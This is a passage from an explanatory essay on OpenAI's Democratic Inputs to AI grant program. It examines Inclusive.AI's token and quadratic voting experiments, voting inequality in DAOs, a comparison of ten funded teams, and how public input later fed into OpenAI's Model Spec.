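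Plural quadratic voting gives less weight to agreement among people who are already connected than to agreement among strangers. Under ordinary quadratic voting, someone who splits 400 tokens among 16 accounts gets 80 votes, as in the earlier example. A plural rule that treated those accounts as a single voter would give them 20 votes, the square root of 400. It could treat 16 friends with 25 tokens each the same way. If the group were less closely connected, the rule would reduce its votes by less.

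This would weaken the incentive to cheat but might hurt the people the project was meant to help. Blind users who know each other through the same organizations would lose votes for agreeing, even if they agree because they have the same problem with a product. The rule also requires knowing who is connected to whom, which is awkward for a platform that offers pseudonymity. The team planned to try the rule with underserved groups whose members already knew each other, partly to study how people vote when they want to benefit their friends. That would have been a good test, but none of the team's later papers on Inclusive.AI, from 2024 to March 2026, reports one, and the political experiment used ordinary quadratic voting.

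The second experiment also lacked proof of personhood. The application had proposed zero-knowledge proofs, which would let people prove that they are real and unique without revealing who they are. But people again signed up by email, and in the 2026 article Sharma and colleagues still list identity checks as future work. In *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of what users want from proof-of-personhood systems, participants asked for credentials that expire and reveal as little personal data as possible. Some also favored checks by video chat, which would need an alternative for blind users. Allen and colleagues point out that identity systems could also distinguish humans from AI. An open vote would need this if people could send AI agents to vote for them.

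In March 2026, the plan to move the platform out of the laboratory was also still a proposal. The 2026 article suggests adding a "Challenge this Response" button to services such as ChatGPT, which would open a discussion of a disputed answer and let users vote on improvements. A Penn State article that followed the journal publication likewise describes a system that Sharma's team "proposed" and mentions no deployment. The move to a politically divisive topic is the only one of the team's main plans that its published work clearly shows it carried out.

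### What 100 DAOs suggest about voting power

The team did continue its research on DAOs themselves. In *Future of Algorithmic Organization*, Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed voting in 100 DAOs, sampled from 2,391 to cover different purposes, treasury sizes and voting systems. They measured inequality in voting power with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all voters have equal power and approaches 1 when a single voter has all of it. The average was 0.79, and 47 of the 91 DAOs in their table scored above 0.9. Gitcoin's own DAO scored 0.993. They estimated that five voters together could pass a proposal in Arbitrum's DAO, and two could in Curve's.

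The 20/80 distribution in the Inclusive.AI experiments has a Gini coefficient of 0.6, so even the groups with unequal token holdings had less inequality than a typical DAO. If everyone puts all their tokens on one option, quadratic voting lowers the Gini coefficient for votes to 0.3. Participants who tolerated the 20/80 distribution might have felt differently about the greater inequality in a typical DAO.

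Voting power was significantly more concentrated in DAOs whose tokens people could buy and sell. A regression in the same study seems to contradict this, but its p-values don't match the text, and the team probably swapped two of them. Sharma and colleagues also write that in many DAOs larger holders vote more often. Their table shows a significant correlation in about 40 of the 91 DAOs, usually a weak one, but not in most of the examples they name. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a newer survey of AI agents and blockchains, cites a comparison by Jungnickel and colleagues that also found more centralization in DAOs that base votes on tokens than in those that base them on shares or reputation.

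For AI governance, how people get tokens therefore matters more than quadratic voting's square-root rule. Inclusive.AI avoided the worst of the problem by using tokens that could only be used for voting. If an AI company sold voting tokens or gave more of them to heavy users, the problem would return, and quadratic voting would only reduce it. Giving each verified person the same number of tokens would work better, but it wouldn't make people vote. Jungnickel and colleagues found low participation under all three systems. The Inclusive.AI experiments couldn't show whether people would vote without being paid, because the team paid everyone to take part.

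## Comparison with the other funded teams, and what OpenAI did next

Most of the other nine teams with OpenAI grants looked for statements that people on opposing sides could accept, or for a few statements that together covered everyone's views, rather than studying how to count votes. At least one team held no vote, and another designed its method as an alternative to Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Moats and Ganguly (2024) therefore overstate the similarity in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* when they describe almost all the projects as variations on Polis. They attribute the similarity to OpenAI's call for applications, which gave a Polis-like system as an example.

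The table compares all ten teams, using their papers, Moats and Ganguly's summaries, and the descriptions OpenAI (2023) posted with the teams' code.

| Team | Who took part | What they were asked for | How answers were combined | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Online participants | Views on guidelines for AI | An algorithm modeled on Community Notes | Guidelines |
| Case Law for AI Policy | Experts and laypeople | Judgments of AI responses to specific cases | Judgments become precedents for similar cases | A collection of cases |
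| Collective Dialogues | About 1,500 US residents per topic | Written answers, and votes on other people's | Ranking by support in the least supportive group | Three policies |
| Deliberation at Scale | Groups of three or four on video calls | Principles for AI | Discussion with an AI moderator | Jointly agreed principles |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | 500 US residents | Values, and which are wiser | Links from less wise to wiser values | A "moral graph" of 85 values |
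| Generative Social Choice | 100 US residents, plus 100 to check the result | Opinions in their own words | A language model guided by a voting algorithm | Five statements |
| Inclusive.AI | About 180 blind people in the US and people in the Global South | Tokens divided among four options | Weighted or quadratic voting | Vote results and ratings of the process |
| Rappler | People in the Philippines | Views on polarizing topics | Linked online and in-person discussions | A consultation process |
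| Recursive Public | An international group and one in Taiwan | Statements about AI, and votes on them | AI grouping of related statements | A map of opinions for further talks |
| Ubuntu-AI | African artists | Their designs and backgrounds | No vote | A platform for paying artists |

Inclusive.AI stands out because it randomly assigned people to different voting rules and different shares of voting power. Two other teams also made comparisons, but of whole methods or finished results. Because Inclusive.AI varied only these two things, it could in principle trace a difference in ratings to one of them. But it spread a small sample over many groups, and it mainly produced knowledge about voting, while other teams produced text that a developer could try to apply.

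### Policies with support across party lines

The Collective Dialogues team came from Remesh, a company with software for large text discussions, and from peace research. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) describe how they wrote policies for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each policy took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000, mostly to recruit 1,500 to 1,600 Americans.

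For each topic, 250 to 300 people first read background material, answered open questions and voted on each other's answers. A typical run collected about 5,000 answers, too many for anyone to read, and nearly 100,000 votes. Each answer got only about 20 votes on average, so software estimated how everyone else would have voted on it. The team then scored each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least. An answer that 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans accept would score 40, while one that 60% of each accept would score 60.

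GPT-4 turned the best-scoring answers into policy clauses, and the organizers chose which to keep. Experts revised the draft, a second group of 250 to 300 people commented on it, and 1,000 people voted on the final version. Overall support was 75% for the medical policy, 78% for vaccines and 81% for wars and conflicts. All three policies had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. Support for individual clauses varied more, from 63% to 95%.

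The team added vaccines to test its process on a divisive subject. At OpenAI's demonstration day in September 2023, it had conceded that its early success might have come from choosing an uncontroversial topic, according to OpenAI's transcript. Under the vaccine policy, the AI should prefer medical journals to a drug company when the two disagree. That gives a developer more guidance than "more specific facts", the winning option in Inclusive.AI's political experiment. But scoring ideas by their support in the least supportive group tends to remove the most disputed ones early, and Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process doesn't directly resolve cases where people can't agree and someone still has to decide.

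The method also protects only the groups that the organizers think to measure. Konya and colleagues compared people by age, gender, religion, race, education and party, but not by disability, so blind users could have rejected a clause without affecting its score.

About 87% of participants in this process found it enjoyable or meaningful, 79% thought the organizers would use their contributions appropriately, and 75% trusted it. Inclusive.AI's participants also rated all three highly, in the same order. High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence for token voting in particular, since people also enjoyed a process without tokens.

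### A short list that no large group would reject

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) turns participants' free-text opinions into a fixed number of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. It allows for disagreement by trying to give each large group its own statement.

Suppose 100 people are assigned five statements, with 20 people to each statement. The list is unfair if, for some rating θ, at least 20 people would all rate the same other statement at θ or higher but rate their own assigned statements below θ. A list with no such group satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. The other statement can be anything a person might write, so the guarantee covers far more than the options on a ballot.

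To do this, the process finds the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, sets them aside, and repeats with the remaining 80. To see why this works, suppose 20 people did have a good reason to complain. When the process set aside the first of them, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen their preferred statement, whose 20th-highest rating would have been at least θ. The statement it chose must therefore have had a 20th-highest rating of at least θ too. This means the person it set aside rated their assigned statement at θ or higher, and has no good reason to complain.

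A language model has to write the statements and predict how each person would rate them, and the proof assumes it does both perfectly. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a version for imperfect models, whose guarantee weakens as the models' errors grow.

In August 2024, after the grant period, the team tested the method on abortion. It collected opinions from 100 US residents, generated five statements, and asked another 100 people to rate them. The team then matched each of these people to a statement so that the average rating was as high as possible, and 84 felt that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The team also asked GPT-4o for five statements based on the same opinions, and 78 people rated those equally highly. The algorithm may have helped, but most of the success seems to come from the language model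 and from having five statements to choose from.

For a project like Inclusive.AI, the size of the protected group matters most. With five statements, a group must make up at least a fifth of the participants for the guarantee to apply. Blind people would fall far short of that in a representative sample, and protecting a group that makes up 1% would take 100 statements.

### Values collected by a chatbot

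Democratic Fine-Tuning, a project of the Meaning Alignment Institute, rests on the idea that people share more values than their political slogans suggest. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested it on 500 Americans. Participants chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl wanted advice about an abortion. Another was about a boy who refused to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons the January 6 rioters used.

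A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, it asked for a story from their own life or about a person they admired. It then wrote a "value card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The team counts something as a value only if people consider it important in itself. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might want it to be open and to be good for an intimate talk, but only the second wish expresses a value.

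Participants then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. When most agreed, the team linked the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. The team ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives a value more credit for beating a highly ranked one.

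About 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, and they rated the process higher than two Polis-style consultations that the team ran for comparison. The value that women who had considered an abortion mentioned most often rose in the PageRank order as more people's judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. If this happened regularly, people with relevant experience could gain influence without anyone deciding in advance who deserved extra votes. Inclusive.AI had suggested giving blind users more tokens for a similar reason. But the evidence is one value in one scenario, which came up in 22% of 60 conversations.

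A bigger weakness is that the team told GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect how persuasive the stories were. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result.

In *OpenAI x DFT*, its report on the grant, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to fine-tune a version of ChatGPT on the graph in future work. It also warned that satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences some people disliked. That warning applies equally to Inclusive.AI's ratings. Klingefjord later raised $5,550 from outside donors toward fine-tuning an open-source model (*Wise AI*).

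### Rappler and Ubuntu-AI

Rappler and Ubuntu-AI also wanted to include people whom AI companies rarely consult. Rappler, a Philippine news organization led by the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, held online focus groups with an AI moderator and in-person ones with human moderators. Meeting in person can bring in people who seldom go online, whereas Inclusive.AI accepted only people who already used AI. Rappler's discussions were hard to transcribe because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper worked less well in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon.

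Ubuntu-AI, led from the University of Michigan, offered African artists payment and credit instead of a vote. Its planned image generator would trace each new picture to the artists whose work it drew on. Moats and Ganguly consider it the only project to give an affected community some ownership of what the AI produced. Ownership gives people bargaining power that a nonbinding vote does not, but it works best for those with something to sell. Blind people who need an AI to describe their surroundings are customers, so they would need another source of influence, such as a binding vote or legal rights.

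### OpenAI's review of the program

In its January 16, 2024 review, OpenAI credited Inclusive.AI with recording how strongly people felt, by letting them divide tokens instead of casting a single vote. It also reported the team's finding that such methods, and methods that give everyone an equal say, were "perceived as more democratic and fair".

The experiment supports only part of this. All four groups could divide their tokens to show how strongly they felt, so there was no group without that option to compare them with. Quadratic voting got higher ratings for fairness but lower ratings on two aspects of democracy. The ratings for quadratic voting with equal tokens give somewhat better support to the point about an equal say.

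OpenAI also reported that many teams saw public opinion change often, even from day to day. It concluded that a good process should be thorough enough to find more lasting values and sensitive or frequent enough to detect meaningful changes. It gave no figures and did not identify the teams. Some of the changes may have occurred because different people answered on different days. Collective Dialogues offers clearer evidence that opinions can change within a session, because support for a policy rose each time after participants had judged its clauses one by one. Inclusive.AI held one vote per group, so it could not measure how long its results would have lasted.

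Most teams struggled to recruit people with little access to digital technology. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave. Inclusive.AI's political experiment later showed a similar link between trust in AI companies and high ratings. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes researchers at a Berkeley workshop in August 2026 still debating whom such samples represent.

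### The criticism by Moats and Ganguly

Moats and Ganguly posted their paper, also listed as *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, in July 2024 and revised it in March 2025. They read the teams' reports and interviewed or emailed members of several teams, but not Inclusive.AI's. They argue that the program assumed that participation must work at a large scale, concern a single general-purpose model, take one standard form, produce abstract principles, end in consensus and involve a representative sample.

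Moats and Ganguly treat Inclusive.AI as a partial exception because it tried several voting methods and sought out groups that a representative sample can overlook. However, their description of the platform is inaccurate. They write that a chatbot moderated focus groups on a modified version of Polis and that people voted on values. The chatbot actually talked with participants individually, and participants voted on options for updating a model. Moats and Ganguly also raise a fair concern that people who distrust AI may not want to discuss it with a chatbot and may need a human moderator.

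Their most useful criticism is that organizers decide too early what the problem is. They held a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata and expected complaints that ChatGPT's quiz questions were too Western. The teachers didn't mind that, but one worried that ChatGPT would write similar questions for schools across the country and that students would learn to predict them. The criticism applies well to Inclusive.AI's first experiment, since many participants cared little about the stereotypes the team had chosen as the topic.

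Moats and Ganguly also cite Marci Harris of the civic technology organization POPVOX, who argues that a process without binding results is only "market research". *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* makes a similar complaint about the whole program. The criticism is a little harsh on a pilot, since researchers can test a voting method without letting the vote change a company's product. It would be a fairer criticism of a company that kept collecting opinions for years without giving up any control.

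Several teams told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI had left them free to work as they liked but did not seem very interested in the results. Some suspected OpenAI already had a plan. OpenAI had not answered the researchers' request for comment by the time they revised their text, and no public reply from OpenAI or the Inclusive.AI team is known.

### From the grants to the Model Spec

OpenAI ended its 2024 review by announcing a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers. The team was to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape models, and to run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. The team was in place by April, according to OpenAI's notice for an event with one of its members.

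In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presents it as a complement to the company's collective alignment work. OpenAI combined the two efforts the following year. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people in preparation for broader public input, and in August the company published the results of a survey of about the same size.

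In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants living in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their choice. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

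Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody checked whether the new wording matched what they had meant.

This went further than the grant experiments, because public opinion led to changes in a document that OpenAI uses to guide training. But it borrowed little from Inclusive.AI. Participants did not discuss the prompts, had no tokens and did not vote on a decision. The exercise was closer to Case Law for AI Policy, which also asked people to judge responses to specific situations, although OpenAI did not credit any of the grant teams. Participants had to read English, and OpenAI focused on preferences that people shared. Both choices make it easier to miss what a small or poorly served group needs.

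The research continued in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which released a dataset of the standards that members of the public use to judge AI responses. OpenAI kept control over the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), published in March, explains that any employee can propose a change and that representatives of several departments approve the final text. It lists public feedback and efforts to gather "democratic inputs" among the reasons for past changes. It also notes that training can lag behind the document, so a change to the Spec does not prove that a model behaves differently.

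On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including human agency and care, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct a model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new part covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. Nothing connects this text to Inclusive.AI's vote, though it resembles "track and apply user preferences", the most popular option among the project's Global South participants. A company also has obvious commercial reasons to make its assistant remember people.

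No known document shows that an Inclusive.AI vote or method changed any OpenAI model. Moats and Ganguly had the impression that OpenAI involved members of the Case Law and Remesh teams, and possibly others, in its later work, but they do not mention anyone from Inclusive.AI.
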